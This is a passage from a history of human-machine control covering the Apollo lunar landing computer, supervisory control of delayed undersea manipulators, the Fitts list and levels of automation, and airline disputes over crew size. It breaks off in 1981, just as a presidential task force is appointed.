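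His evidence that this would help was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had plotted the graphs, the answers were obvious. He admitted that a sample of only himself was inadequate.

Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" mentions SAGE by name only once, as a system that suggests courses of action, but some of its criticism fits SAGE closely. Licklider reported that in laboratory experiments, teams did better when they coordinated informally around one large display than when they sat at individual consoles, as SAGE operators did, and a computer correlated their actions. He also observed that people give each other goals but have to give computers step-by-step instructions, and he wanted computers that would accept goals.

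SAGE's designers described its operators differently from Licklider. Everett and colleagues wrote that people were there mainly for tactical judgement, and that they recognised some patterns faster than any computer of the time. Each account seems right about some of the operators. Licklider's fits the airman who fine-tuned the height antenna for the computer, while the designers' fits the weapons director, who used the computer's help to make decisions. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, conceding that machines would probably do most thinking in the end. He put the interval before then at perhaps 15 years, though he wrote that it "may be 10 or 500".

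### Five programs for landing on the Moon

Apollo's lunar module carried two astronauts and a computer with about 38,000 words of memory. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, gives an account of the landing by one of the programmers who wrote its software at MIT. The descent had five programs, which divided the work differently:

| Program | Phase | What the computer did | What the commander could do |
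|---|---|---|---|
| P63 | Braking | Controlled attitude (the direction the craft pointed) and thrust | Monitor, or abort |
| P64 | Approach | Flew towards a landing point and displayed where it was | Move the landing point |
| P65 | Automatic final descent | Flew the craft down to the surface | Monitor, or take over |
| P66 | Rate-of-descent control | Adjusted thrust to hold a chosen rate of descent | Tilt the craft and change the rate |
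| P67 | Full manual | Supplied readings and stabilised attitude | Control attitude and throttle |

P63 began at about 50,000 feet and lasted about eight minutes, using the engine to shed the craft's horizontal speed. The crew's main decision in this phase was whether to trust the landing radar. The computer had been estimating the craft's height by adding up accelerations, and the radar now measured it directly. The software checked that the radar readings were reasonable but would not use them until the crew, with Houston's agreement, told it to. On Apollo 11, Buzz Aldrin called up the difference between the two heights, which was about 2,900 feet. This was within the expected error, so he keyed in the approval.

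At about 7,400 feet, program P64 took over and pitched the craft forward so that the astronauts could see the ground ahead. The commander's window had a scale marked in degrees on both its inner and outer panes. When he lined up the two sets of marks, his eye was in the right place. The computer displayed a two-digit number, and he looked past that number on the scale to see where the craft would land if he did nothing. The computer turned the craft to keep this spot in line with the scale. To change the spot, he clicked the hand controller forwards, backwards or sideways. Each click moved the landing point by a fixed angle, and the computer worked out a new path and displayed a new number. A second number showed how many seconds he had left to make changes.

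Each click moved the landing point by a fixed angle, so the distance it moved along the ground shrank as the craft came down. If the commander is at height *h* and looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, a small change δ in that angle (in radians) moves the point along the ground by about *h*δ/sin²θ. At 45°, one degree moves the point about 175 feet from a height of 5,000 feet and about 17 feet from 500. The commander could therefore make a rough choice early and refine it on the way down. He also gave the computer a goal and let it work out the course, as Licklider had asked for nine years before the first landing.

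### What "manual" meant

On Apollo 11, the number on the scale marked a spot just short of a large crater surrounded by rocks. At 650 feet, Neil Armstrong decided he could not stop before the crater and switched the autopilot from "AUTO" to "ATT HOLD" (attitude hold). He entered P66 at 430 feet and landed 2 minutes and 20 seconds later.

Armstrong steered the lunar module through a computer during the landing, which people usually call manual. Hackaday's *Don Eyles Walks Us Through the Lunar Module Source Code* (2016) describes the craft as fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's controls send requests to a computer instead of operating the thrusters directly. When Armstrong pushed the stick, he requested a speed of rotation, and the autopilot fired the thrusters to produce it. When he let go, the autopilot stopped the rotation and held the craft where it was pointing. With his left hand, he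 worked a switch that changed the rate of descent by one foot per second with each flick, and the computer set the engine's thrust to match.

Attitude hold made the task much easier because the stick set speed. Without it, a spacecraft responds to its thrusters by accelerating, which is the hardest response for a pilot to control. Horizontal movement was still difficult because the commander had to tilt the craft, wait for the engine to build up sideways speed, and then tilt back to stop it. Dust confused Armstrong's sense of this motion near the ground, and he called some of his own control movements "possibly spastic".

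The computer's control of the throttle also had a fault, which nobody noticed until after Apollo 12. While the commanders were tilting the craft in P66, the engine's thrust had swung up and down by about 25%. One reason was that the motion sensors sat about four feet in front of the craft's centre of mass, so a quick tilt moved them up or down, and the computer treated this as a change in the craft's vertical speed. The other was that the computer overcorrected for the lag between a throttle command and the change in thrust. The engine's documentation listed a lag of 0.3 seconds, but improvements to the engine had reduced it to about 0.075 seconds. Eyles had programmed the computer to compensate for 0.2 seconds, which seemed enough in simulations. His colleague Allan Klumpp later found that 0.2 had left the throttle barely stable and that 0.3 would have made it unstable. Eyles concludes that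 Apollo 11 would not have landed if he had used the documented figure, and he invites somebody without a stake in the matter to check.

### The 1201 and 1202 alarms

Apollo 11's more famous computer trouble began with the rendezvous radar, which the astronauts would need for finding the command module after leaving the Moon. They had it switched on during the landing, in a setting that should have been harmless. But two electrical supplies that served its antenna were locked to the same frequency without being in step. The circuits that read the antenna's two angles therefore received contradictory signals, and they sent the computer a stream of meaningless counts, up to 6,400 a second for each angle. Each count took 11.7 millionths of a second to process, so the pair could use up

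2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 ≈ 0.15

of the computer's time. Later tests by Grumman, the craft's builder, put the maximum loss at 13.36%.

During braking, the computer had more than 15% of its time to spare. This fell to perhaps 13% after the landing radar locked on. When Aldrin called up the height comparison, it fell to 10% or less, and the computer had more work than it could finish in the time available.

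Every two seconds the computer started a long job called SERVICER, which updated the craft's position, steered, set the throttle and refreshed the displays. When the computer was short of time, a new SERVICER began before the previous one had finished, and each kept its own memory. There was room for only eight jobs at once, and only five of them could have the extra space needed for long calculations. The computer raised alarm 1202 when there was no basic memory free for a new job, and alarm 1201 when the extra space ran out.

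Either alarm made the software restart itself. The programmers had added this ability about a year earlier so that the computer could survive an interruption, such as a power failure, during a landing. Vital jobs recorded their progress at safe points and resumed from the last one. A restart kept only the newest SERVICER and dropped the earlier unfinished ones, along with any job the programmers had not protected, including Aldrin's height comparison.

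SERVICER, the job that flew the craft, had the lowest priority of those running because it was so long that it would have held up all the others. The computer still kept it because the programmers had separately marked it as essential. The common claim that the computer shed its low-priority jobs is therefore not quite accurate.

When the first alarm came, neither the crew nor the programmers listening in Massachusetts knew the cause. Armstrong asked Houston for a reading. The decision fell to Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer. He had recently taken part in a review of the computer's alarms, which concluded that a 1202 was a "go" unless it occurred too often or the craft left its path. Jack Garman of NASA, in the back room, said "go", and Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up because, he later explained, he was too scared to speak. Bales's answer reached the crew half a minute after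 the alarm. He and his colleagues had continued the landing by applying a rule about symptoms, agreed in advance, without knowing what was wrong. George Silver, an engineer who had seen the radar fault in earlier tests, worked out the cause but could not get the explanation to Houston until the next morning.

In P64 the restarts stopped helping, because the essential work alone now left less than 10% of the computer's time free. Three more alarms came within 40 seconds. Armstrong then switched to attitude hold because of the crater, and this also reduced the computer's load. P66 reduced it further, and there were no more alarms.

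Armstrong said afterwards that he would normally have been studying the landing site during those minutes, but that most of the crew's attention was inside the cockpit, on clearing the alarms and on whether they could continue. Although the software recovered from each overload in moments, the crew lost much of the time the designers had set aside for choosing where to land.

### Why the commanders took over

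David Mindell's history *Digital Apollo* (2008) records that all six commanders took control from the computer and landed with a hand on the stick, which in practice meant using P66. None let P65, the automatic landing program, finish a landing, so the landings cannot show whether it would have done worse.

Somebody had to choose the landing spot because the landing radar measured height and speed but could not recognise a boulder. That does not explain why Armstrong took over the flying, since a commander could choose the spot with clicks in P64 and leave the flying to the computer. Armstrong had said before the mission that he did not plan to use the clicks, so he had decided how to land before he saw any rocks.

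Training better explains why commanders took manual control. A commander had to be ready to land by hand if the automatic system failed, and the worst time to take over would be a few seconds before touchdown. Smith had argued in 1967 that only a pilot who keeps up with a control loop can take it over well. A commander who had practised taking over had little reason to wait for a failure.

Professional pride is another possible explanation. Mindell tells the story of the computer alongside that of the astronauts' desire to control their own spacecraft, and one would expect test pilots to take over in all six landings, as they did. But one would expect the same if either of the other explanations were true. The best evidence that pride was not the only reason is that John Young, who later commanded Apollo 16, asked for more automation, so long as he still chose the landing spot. He wanted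 the computer to show, during P66, where the craft would come to hover if he handed back control of its attitude at that instant. Eyles and his colleagues programmed this, and it made very precise landings easier in simulators, but it never flew.

Notes on a lecture that Eyles gave at MIT describe NASA as looking for a balance between trusting the computer with everything and making the crew check it constantly. The case for having people aboard was strongest when the computer received false information. Before the Apollo 14 landing, a faulty switch was sending a signal that could have triggered an abort. Eyles had written the code that monitored the switch, and the workaround made the program behave as though an abort were already in progress. Houston radioed the procedure to the astronauts, who entered it in 61 keystrokes.

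## How did one operator come to supervise a robot under the sea?

The Apollo commanders sat inside the craft they controlled, so they saw the effect of each movement almost at once. An operator on Earth working a mechanical arm on the Moon would see the effect seconds later. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip at five to six seconds for signals that pass through a relay satellite. Distances under the sea are shorter, but radio barely penetrates seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 5,000 feet.

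Under the crossover model, a pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds who works through a link that adds 3.5 seconds would have to lower his crossover frequency from 3 radians per second to about 0.24 to keep the same phase margin. He could then follow only movements that take longer than about 26 seconds per cycle, which is far too slow for picking things up.

### Move and wait

At MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell measured how delay affected the time people took to complete a simple task, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963). According to a later study of remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, subjects used a remote hand that could move in two directions to grasp a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds.

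Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They moved the hand part of the way, stopped, and waited to see where it had gone before correcting it. Each movement is open-loop, and the operator closes the loop only during the pause. Because operators using this strategy never react to an out-of-date picture, they avoid the growing swings that delay causes in continuous control.

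The pauses also make the completion time predictable. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a formula with separate terms for moving, waiting and grasping. If t₀ stands for everything that would take time even without a delay, it becomes

t = t₀ + N(tr + td) + td

where N is the number of moves that need a wait, tr is the operator's reaction time and td is the delay. Suppose a task takes 4 seconds without delay and needs 8 waits, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds, and the delay is 3.5 seconds. The total is 4 + 8 × 3.7 + 3.5, or about 37 seconds. An operator who moved twice as fast would save at most 2 seconds, but one who managed with a single wait fewer would save 3.7.

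Ferrell could use data collected without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one. The number of waits depended on the task's difficulty, which he measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the distance moved and the permitted error. Each halving of the permitted error therefore added about the same number of waits.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black tested the result on a mechanical arm with six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. He delayed the camera's picture by threading one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the picture and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape. The tape ran at 7.5 inches per second, so the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials altogether.

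All three students adopted move-and-wait without instruction. Their tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay, and the average time rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay affected final positioning most, because a student might make many small moves and wait after each. It also created a physical problem that the formula leaves out. The remote arm copied the student's arm, so he had to hold still during every wait, and even breathing could spoil his aim. Black recommended adding a brake to address this.

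The students moved more accurately with practice, but practice does not seem to make a delay feel natural. According to *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments*, Held and colleagues found that people were essentially unable to adapt their movements to a delay as short as 0.3 seconds.

People start waiting at different delays in different tasks. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, published in 2025, many participants were already moving and waiting at 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. In the earlier surgical study, where people guided a robot's tip through a series of gates, the strategy appeared at about 1.5 seconds. Waiting was slow, but people used it to stay accurate. When the experimenters then set a pace that left little time for pauses, accuracy tended to get worse at the longer delays, and some people could not finish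 in the 90 seconds allowed.

### Closing the loop at the far end

A designer cannot make sound or radio travel faster, so it is more useful to reduce N. One way is to have a computer on the remote machine make the small corrections. According to Farajiparvar and colleagues, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 to deal with delay. If the operator in the example above could hand over the whole task with one order, he would see the result after 11.5 seconds instead of 37, even if the machine took 8 seconds to do a 4-second job.

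An early test was less encouraging. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), operators moved a pair of jaws on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could work the jaws by hand or use three automatic routines. One grasped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set it down and let go. The delay was 12.8 seconds, long enough that visitors applauded one man for completing a run by hand.

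With all three routines, one operator's commands fell from about 30 per run to 20, and the other's from 24 to 16. Both found the task much easier. But the first operator's time barely changed, from 210 seconds to 207, and the second's rose from 230 to 286. Without a delay, the routines made both men about 50% slower, which irritated them.

The calculation assumed a single order, but McCandlish's operators were giving 16 to 20 commands. They had to position the jaws before each routine could work, and they still waited to check that it had worked. McCandlish noted that they had at first thought they only had to press switches, although the job required them to judge distances and timing.

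Much of this research was meant for space. Verplank writes in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* that NASA considered special displays for driving unmanned vehicles on the Moon from Earth, "but sent men instead". By the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory was working on the sea, where sending people was expensive and dangerous. Many commercial divers were dying in the North Sea, and a crewed submersible needed a pressure hull and life support. Fixed automation could not replace people because many undersea jobs are different each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. The laboratory therefore proposed adding a modest computer to a teleoperator and leaving the planning and the harder decisions to a person.

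### Sharing and trading

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators is now best known for its ten-level scale of automation, but their laboratory also used a simpler distinction between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when one hands the task over completely and may later take it back. Apollo's commanders shared control with the computer in P66 and would have traded it by taking over from the automatic landing in P65.

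When the operator and the computer share control, the computer can relieve him of part of the work or extend what he can do. When he trades control to it, the computer can replace him or back him up in case he fails.

The supervisor has four tasks. He plans an action, perhaps by trying it on a model before risking the real arm, and then orders it. While the machine carries it out, he monitors it and makes adjustments. If something goes wrong, he intervenes: the computer returns control to him and he works the arm directly. Sheridan's group acknowledged that it had no quantitative theory for this scheme, but used it to decide what an experimental machine should be able to do.

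### A program for removing a nut

That machine was SUPERMAN, which Thurston Brooks developed at MIT for his thesis. It joined a minicomputer to the same model of electric arm that Black had used. The operator could work the arm by hand or build a program by pressing buttons, each for one command. He recorded a position by moving the arm there and pressing a button, and he set a force or a distance by turning a knob.

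This is Brooks's example of a program for taking a nut off a bolt, where Y is the direction along the bolt:

| Line | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RELATIVE | Shifts the recorded positions to fit wherever the hand is at the start |
| 2 | LABEL 1 | Marks the start of the loop |
| 3 | DPATH | Brings the hand to its recorded position on the nut and stops it there |
| 4 | GRASP 200 | Closes the jaws with a set force |
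| 5 | DPATH | Turns the hand 180° |
| 6 | INCREMENT Y 300 | Pulls the hand away from the bolt by a set distance |
| 7 | IF FORCE Y > 100 | Leads to line 8 if the force is above 100, and otherwise skips to line 9 |
| 8 | GOTO 2 | The nut is still on, so jumps to line 10 |
| 9 | GOTO 3 | The nut is off, so jumps to line 14 |
| 10 | LABEL 2 | Marks the steps for another turn |
| 11 | INCREMENT Y −300 | Moves the hand back by the same distance |
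| 12 | OPEN | Lets go of the nut |
| 13 | GOTO 1 | Returns to line 2 |
| 14 | LABEL 3 | Marks the end |

The program tests whether the nut is loose by tugging at it. If the thread still holds the nut, the arm meets resistance, goes back, lets go, and takes a fresh grip for another half turn. If the nut is loose, the hand comes away easily and the program ends. The arm's own force measurements guide these steps in a closed loop, so on a remote vehicle none of the corrections would have to wait for a signal from the operator.

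Line 1 let one program work on nuts in different places and at different angles. The operator found the nut, put the robot's hand on it and pressed a button. A second program, for dropping the nut in a box, began with the command ABSOLUTE because the box never moved. The operator could join the two programs and store them under a single button.

The operator had to keep watching because the program did not check for two ways the force test could fail. If the jaws missed the nut or slipped off it, the tug would meet no resistance, and the program would treat the nut as removed. If the nut was stuck so firmly that the jaws slid round it, the tug might meet resistance every time, and the arm would repeat the loop until somebody stopped it.

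To intervene, the operator pressed STOP or pulled on the hand control, and the computer entered a state called TAKEOVER. This kind of remote arm normally copies the position of a "master" arm in the operator's hand, but while a program was running, only the remote arm moved. TAKEOVER dealt with the resulting mismatch, which the operator had to resolve before he could return to manual control or continue the program. Sperry's engineers had faced a similar problem when a helmsman switched to the gyropilot with the wrong course set.

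### The experiments

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control:

| Manual control | How the operator moved the arm |
|---|---|
| Switches | Set each part of the arm moving with its own switch |
| Joystick | Pushed a stick further to make the arm move faster |
| Master-slave | Moved a master arm, whose position the remote arm copied |
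| Force-reflecting master-slave | Did the same, and also felt the forces on the remote arm |

Subjects performed six tasks: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting thirteen samples into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and filling a bucket with soil using a shovel. They watched through one or two television cameras. The full design needed 1,120 runs, which Brooks and Sheridan cut to 680 because the computer always took the same time on some parts of the work.

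Seven people took part, but only three did each of the first four tasks. Brooks, one of the seven, had more than 200 hours of practice, and only he did the valve and digging tasks. Four others had trained until they stopped improving, and the last two had only three hours of training.

Supervisory control was faster than switches, the joystick and ordinary master-slave control, but slightly slower than force-reflecting control. All of these manual controls led to more errors than supervisory control, mostly collisions and dropped objects. Supervisory control did introduce one new error, pressing the wrong button and sending a sample to the wrong bucket.

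The computer lost time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people adapted their movements as they went. Brooks and Sheridan still saw no reason in principle why a computer should be slower than force-reflecting control, since it could copy the operator's best movements.

The largest gains were in fetching and returning the tool. The rack never moved, so the arm could repeat a recorded movement when the operator pressed a button. This is closer to ordinary factory automation than to supervision. For the nut and the samples, the operator first had to guide the hand into place, which took longer with the clumsier manual controls, so a supervised arm still needed good manual control.

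Brooks and Sheridan also noticed that subjects wanted rests between manual runs because they were tired and bored, but did the supervisory runs one after another without complaint. They had not planned this comparison, and they said it needed a proper experiment.

None of these tests included a delay, although delay was the original reason for supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan expected its advantage to grow with delay. There is good reason to agree in the case of the one manual method that beat it, because that method used force feedback, and Black mentions that Ferrell had found delayed force feedback to cause instability. The operator feels the push late, and it moves his hand when he no longer needs it. The advantage may not be large, though, since McCandlish's operators had a long delay and saved little or no time. But his routines were crude, and another system, which novices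 could program in a readable language called ARM, did show an advantage with a delay of three seconds.

### Predicting the picture

Supervisory control reduces waiting by closing a loop at the robot's end. Verplank, who worked in the same laboratory, tried to reduce waiting at the operator's end, for an undersea vehicle that had no cable and sent pictures back by sound.

For such a vehicle, the amount of data in each picture adds to the delay from the signal's travel time. Verplank assumed a coarse picture of 80,000 bits and a link that carried 10,000 bits per second, so a new picture could arrive only every 8 seconds. With one second of travel each way, at least 10 seconds passed between the camera taking a picture and the vehicle receiving the operator's response to it. McCandlish had already found that still pictures at intervals were good enough for moving his simulated jaws, and one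 of his subjects preferred them to brief moving ones. But a vehicle can travel a long way between pictures.

Verplank's solution was a predictor display. A computer beside the operator used a simple model of the vehicle to calculate where his commands would have taken it, and drew a symbol there over the latest picture. The symbol moved as soon as he moved the joystick, so he could steer it continuously and let the vehicle follow.

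In a simulation, the operator had to follow two ridges on an artificial seabed. Without the symbol, he could keep track of a ridge only by going extremely slowly, and following one took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the symbol, he followed both in three minutes, using 23 pictures.

Verplank then let the operator request each picture instead of sending one every 8 seconds. Operators took about as long to finish the course, but needed only a half to a third as many pictures. Requesting pictures was also less confusing. When pictures came automatically, an operator who made a short move might see no sign of it in the next picture, because the camera had taken that picture before his command arrived. With pictures on request, he moved, asked and waited, which was a more efficient form of the old strategy.

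The predictor is only as accurate as its model. Verplank's simulated sea had no currents, and the vehicle kept a constant height automatically. A real current would carry the vehicle away from the symbol, and the operator would not see the difference until the next picture arrived. Verplank suggested using such differences to estimate the current, and called his results "at best preliminary". In 2020, Farajiparvar and colleagues still described delay as an unsolved problem. They expected future systems to predict the operator's intentions and the delay as well as the robot's movements.

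Most undersea repair vehicles kept their cables, which carry commands and video with almost no delay. This removes much of the original reason for supervisory control. In 2025 and 2026, pilots still do most of the handling themselves with joysticks or small master arms, while a computer holds the vehicle's depth and heading. Survey vehicles without cables are closer to traded control, because they follow a route loaded before the dive. An arm that removes a nut after the operator points it out is still unusual in commercial work. Some cabled vehicles now have a delay again because their pilots work from offices on shore, and a link through a geostationary satellite adds about half a second to the round trip.

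## How was it decided which tasks people kept?

Brooks's undersea arm could take a nut off a bolt, but a person still had to find the nut and watch for slips. Engineers call this division of tasks between people and machines function allocation, and from 1951 they had a written guide to it. Airlines, unions and regulators bargained over the division, and two airlines could decide differently for the same aircraft.

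### Fitts's list

In 1950, the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to plan research for future air traffic control. To work out which jobs controllers and pilots should keep, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the time. Engineers still call the result the Fitts list:

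| Better at it | Ability | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting faint light or sound | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Recognising patterns | A driver knows her own car from any angle, clean or dusty |
| People | Improvising | A machine tries only the solutions its designer planned |
| People | Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | A controller remembers emergencies he has seen or heard about |
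| People | Reasoning inductively | Scientists form new principles from masses of data |
| People | Exercising judgement | A controller can handle an emergency unlike any before it |
| Machines | Responding quickly, smoothly and with great force | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start correcting by instruments |
| Machines | Doing routine, repetitive work | Machines do not get bored |
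| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Controllers ask pilots to confirm critical information, in case they missed or forgot it |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A machine can check every deduction from the rules it has |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | A person can work effectively on only one hard problem at a time |

Fitts and his colleagues called their list of what people and machines each do better a starting point, and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Machines have since overtaken people in several of the abilities the list credited to people, including detecting faint light and recognizing many kinds of patterns.

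Taken literally, the list gives each task to people or machines according to which does it better, but the report it comes from also says that people's jobs should be active and interesting, because bored people stop paying attention. The report adds that a pilot who always uses automatic landing equipment may lose the skill of landing by hand.

Fitts and colleagues proposed that "machines should monitor humans". They were most sceptical of the reverse, in which a machine does the work and a person watches for faults. They argued that people are poor at keeping watch, and that nobody can take over air traffic in an emergency without having followed it for some time beforehand. Under their proposal, equipment could, for example, stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, as people kept the traffic moving and automatic equipment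 guarded against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the project, expected readers to dispute the point, and wrote in his foreword that experiments could settle it.

### Ten levels for one turn

The Fitts list has no place for a decision that a person and a computer make together. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, filled the gap with a scale of ten levels. Suppose that a ship will pass too close to another one crossing from its right, and that the officer on watch can turn or slow down. The levels would then work like this:

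| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer chooses a new course and gives it to the computer to steer |
| 2 | The computer lists the courses and speeds that would avoid the other ship |
| 3 | The computer lists them and suggests one, perhaps 20° to starboard |
| 4 | The computer selects the turn, and the officer may or may not make it |
| 5 | The computer selects the turn and makes it if the officer approves |
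| 6 | The computer selects the turn and tells the officer in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer makes the turn and always tells the officer afterwards |
| 8 | The computer makes the turn and tells the officer only if he asks |
| 9 | The computer makes the turn and tells the officer if its program determines that he should know |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to turn at all, and whether to tell the officer |

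The levels of the scale don't all differ in the same way. Up to level 4, the officer makes the final choice, and the levels differ in how much the computer helps him choose. At level 5 the computer acts only if he approves, while at level 6 it acts unless he vetoes the action. Above level 6, he can't affect the turn before it happens, and the levels differ mainly in what the computer tells him about it. A single number can't describe a system that, for example, asks for approval but hides the alternatives.

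Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed part of this problem by rating automation separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ship's radar can then plot every nearby vessel automatically while the officer still chooses the course. They also reworded the levels. Level 6 had given the person "plenty of time" to stop the computer's action, but the new wording allowed only a restricted time for a veto. That limit matters a great deal to an officer at the other end of the bridge, who has to reach the controls before it expires.

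### Consent and exception

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, called the arrangement at level 5 *management by consent* and the one at level 6 *management by exception*. The automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts at level 5, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the pilot overrides it.

On a single flight, some of the flight computer's actions require the pilot's confirmation and others do not. A pilot who enters a new route has to confirm it before the aircraft follows it. At the end of each leg of that route, the computer turns the aircraft onto the next without further confirmation.

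Billings argued that because the pilot is responsible for the flight, he must be in command, and that he can command only what he is involved in and informed about. This favours requiring his consent before the automation acts, but consent takes time, and a pilot who has to give it often may stop thinking about it. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter later found that airline pilots generally preferred consent. In a simulator, though, pilots often failed to notice that a change they were approving conflicted with their goals.

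### What the lists leave out

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines was the wrong way to start dividing tasks between them. To compare them on a task, an engineer must describe it in terms that apply to both. An engineer who can describe a task that precisely can usually build a machine to do it, and the machine will probably do it better. The comparison therefore favours the machine, and people are left with the tasks nobody has managed to specify. Licklider had made a similar complaint about SAGE, where operators filled the gaps in the automation.

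Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks. This is good advice but hard to follow, because it doesn't tell the designer of a ship's bridge, for example, whether the system should ask the officer for approval.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a different criticism in 2002, arguing that a designer cannot hand one task on a list to a machine and leave the rest of the person's job unchanged. When a flight computer takes over navigation, for example, the pilot has to type in waypoints, check that the computer has the right ones, and work out what it will do next. None of these tasks was on the designer's original list. Dekker and Woods directed this criticism at the newer four-stage model as well as at Fitts, and thought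 designers should instead ask how people and automation could work together.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues turned that question into a design method. They begin with interdependence, the ways each party relies on the other even when only one is doing the task. For every step, the designer works out who could do it, who could help, and what each would need to observe, predict and direct. On the ship, the computer might plan and steer the whole turn, but the officer would still have two needs that a level of automation doesn't specify: to see the planned track in advance, and to have a way to tell the computer about a small wooden boat that the radar had missed.

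They also tested the idea on teams of people and software agents that had to deliver coloured blocks. Making the agents more autonomous gave the person less to do, but it also made it harder to tell what the agents were doing, and this could make the team perform worse.

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou asked in 2014 why the Fitts list had survived. They judged it by the standards used for scientific theories, such as simplicity, plausibility and breadth, and concluded that it did well. In their view, it captures the most important regularity in automation: designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person, and otherwise automating it makes little sense.

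The defence works better for predicting what designers will automate than for designing the work left to people. Fitts's list still explains why autopilots took over holding a course long before choosing one. It doesn't predict what the helmsman's job will be like afterwards, and Dekker and Woods seem right that much of the trouble starts there. Despite the criticism, the ten levels are still useful for a narrower purpose, which is making designers specify what happens if the person does not respond.

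### Changing the division in flight

Lists and scales usually fix the division of work before anybody uses the machine. From 1986 to 1992, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA funded the Pilot's Associate, a system that could change that division during a flight. It was intended for single-seat fighters, whose pilots had nobody to share the work with. Lockheed led one version and McDonnell Douglas another.

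The Associate was a group of expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. Separate programs checked the aircraft's equipment, assessed threats, planned the route and planned tactics. Another managed the cockpit displays. To do this, it had to infer what the pilot was trying to do, because a pilot in combat has no time to explain it to a computer.

Lockheed's version compared the pilot's actions with a network of goals and the plans that could achieve them. If an action fitted a plan already in progress, nothing changed. If it didn't, the program looked for another plan or goal that would explain it. Suppose a pilot who has been closing on a target turns hard and releases chaff. Both actions fit evading a missile rather than attacking, so the program switches to the evasion plan and shows the information it requires. If the program found no explanation, the action might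 have been a mistake.

The inferred plan also determined which tasks needed doing, and the pilot's instructions limited who could do them. He could decide before the flight what the Associate could do alone and what it could only propose. He could accept a proposal by starting to carry it out. The designers also required that controlling the Associate take less effort than it saved.

Early demonstrations ran much more slowly than a real flight. By the end of the programme, Lockheed's version ran in real time in a simulator with pilots at the controls. This showed that a computer could follow a pilot's intentions fast enough to be useful, at least in situations its designers had prepared for. The simulator runs were much weaker evidence about combat, where an opponent tries to do things nobody has planned for.

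The Air Force did not put the Associate into service, but the Army built a successor for helicopters in the 1990s. Its designers added a small panel that showed the computer's estimate of what the crew was doing, with buttons to correct it. Without the panel, a pilot might see that his displays had changed but not know why.

In *A Survey of USN Aircrew Attitudes*, Britt and Cain (1993) asked Navy pilots and the flight officers who sat with them whether a computer could replace a crew member. Somebody's job was also at stake in that question, and airline crews had already been arguing about it for decades.

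### One aircraft, two crew sizes

In 1948, after a series of accidents, the US government required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. The rule covered the first jet airliners, so they flew with three people in the cockpit. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight threshold for new aircraft with criteria based on workload, and certified the DC-9 for a crew of two.

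Labor disputes and local flying conditions helped determine the crew size of the Boeing 737. The FAA certified the aircraft for two pilots in 1967, but federal arbitrators set United Air Lines' crew at three in 1970. A year later, another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly it with two because Aloha had light traffic and fair weather. Wien, an Alaskan airline, had to carry three from 1973. When it tried to change to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike. A presidential board ended the dispute in 1979 by getting both sides to accept two.

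Unions also fought each other over the third seat. In 1961, federal mediators decided that the seat at one airline belonged to a pilot, not a flight engineer, which led to labour disputes at other airlines.

The argument intensified in August 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger and more automated DC-9, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force of three: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, a NASA pilot; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. He gave them 120 days to judge the DC-9-80 and the next generation of airliners, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

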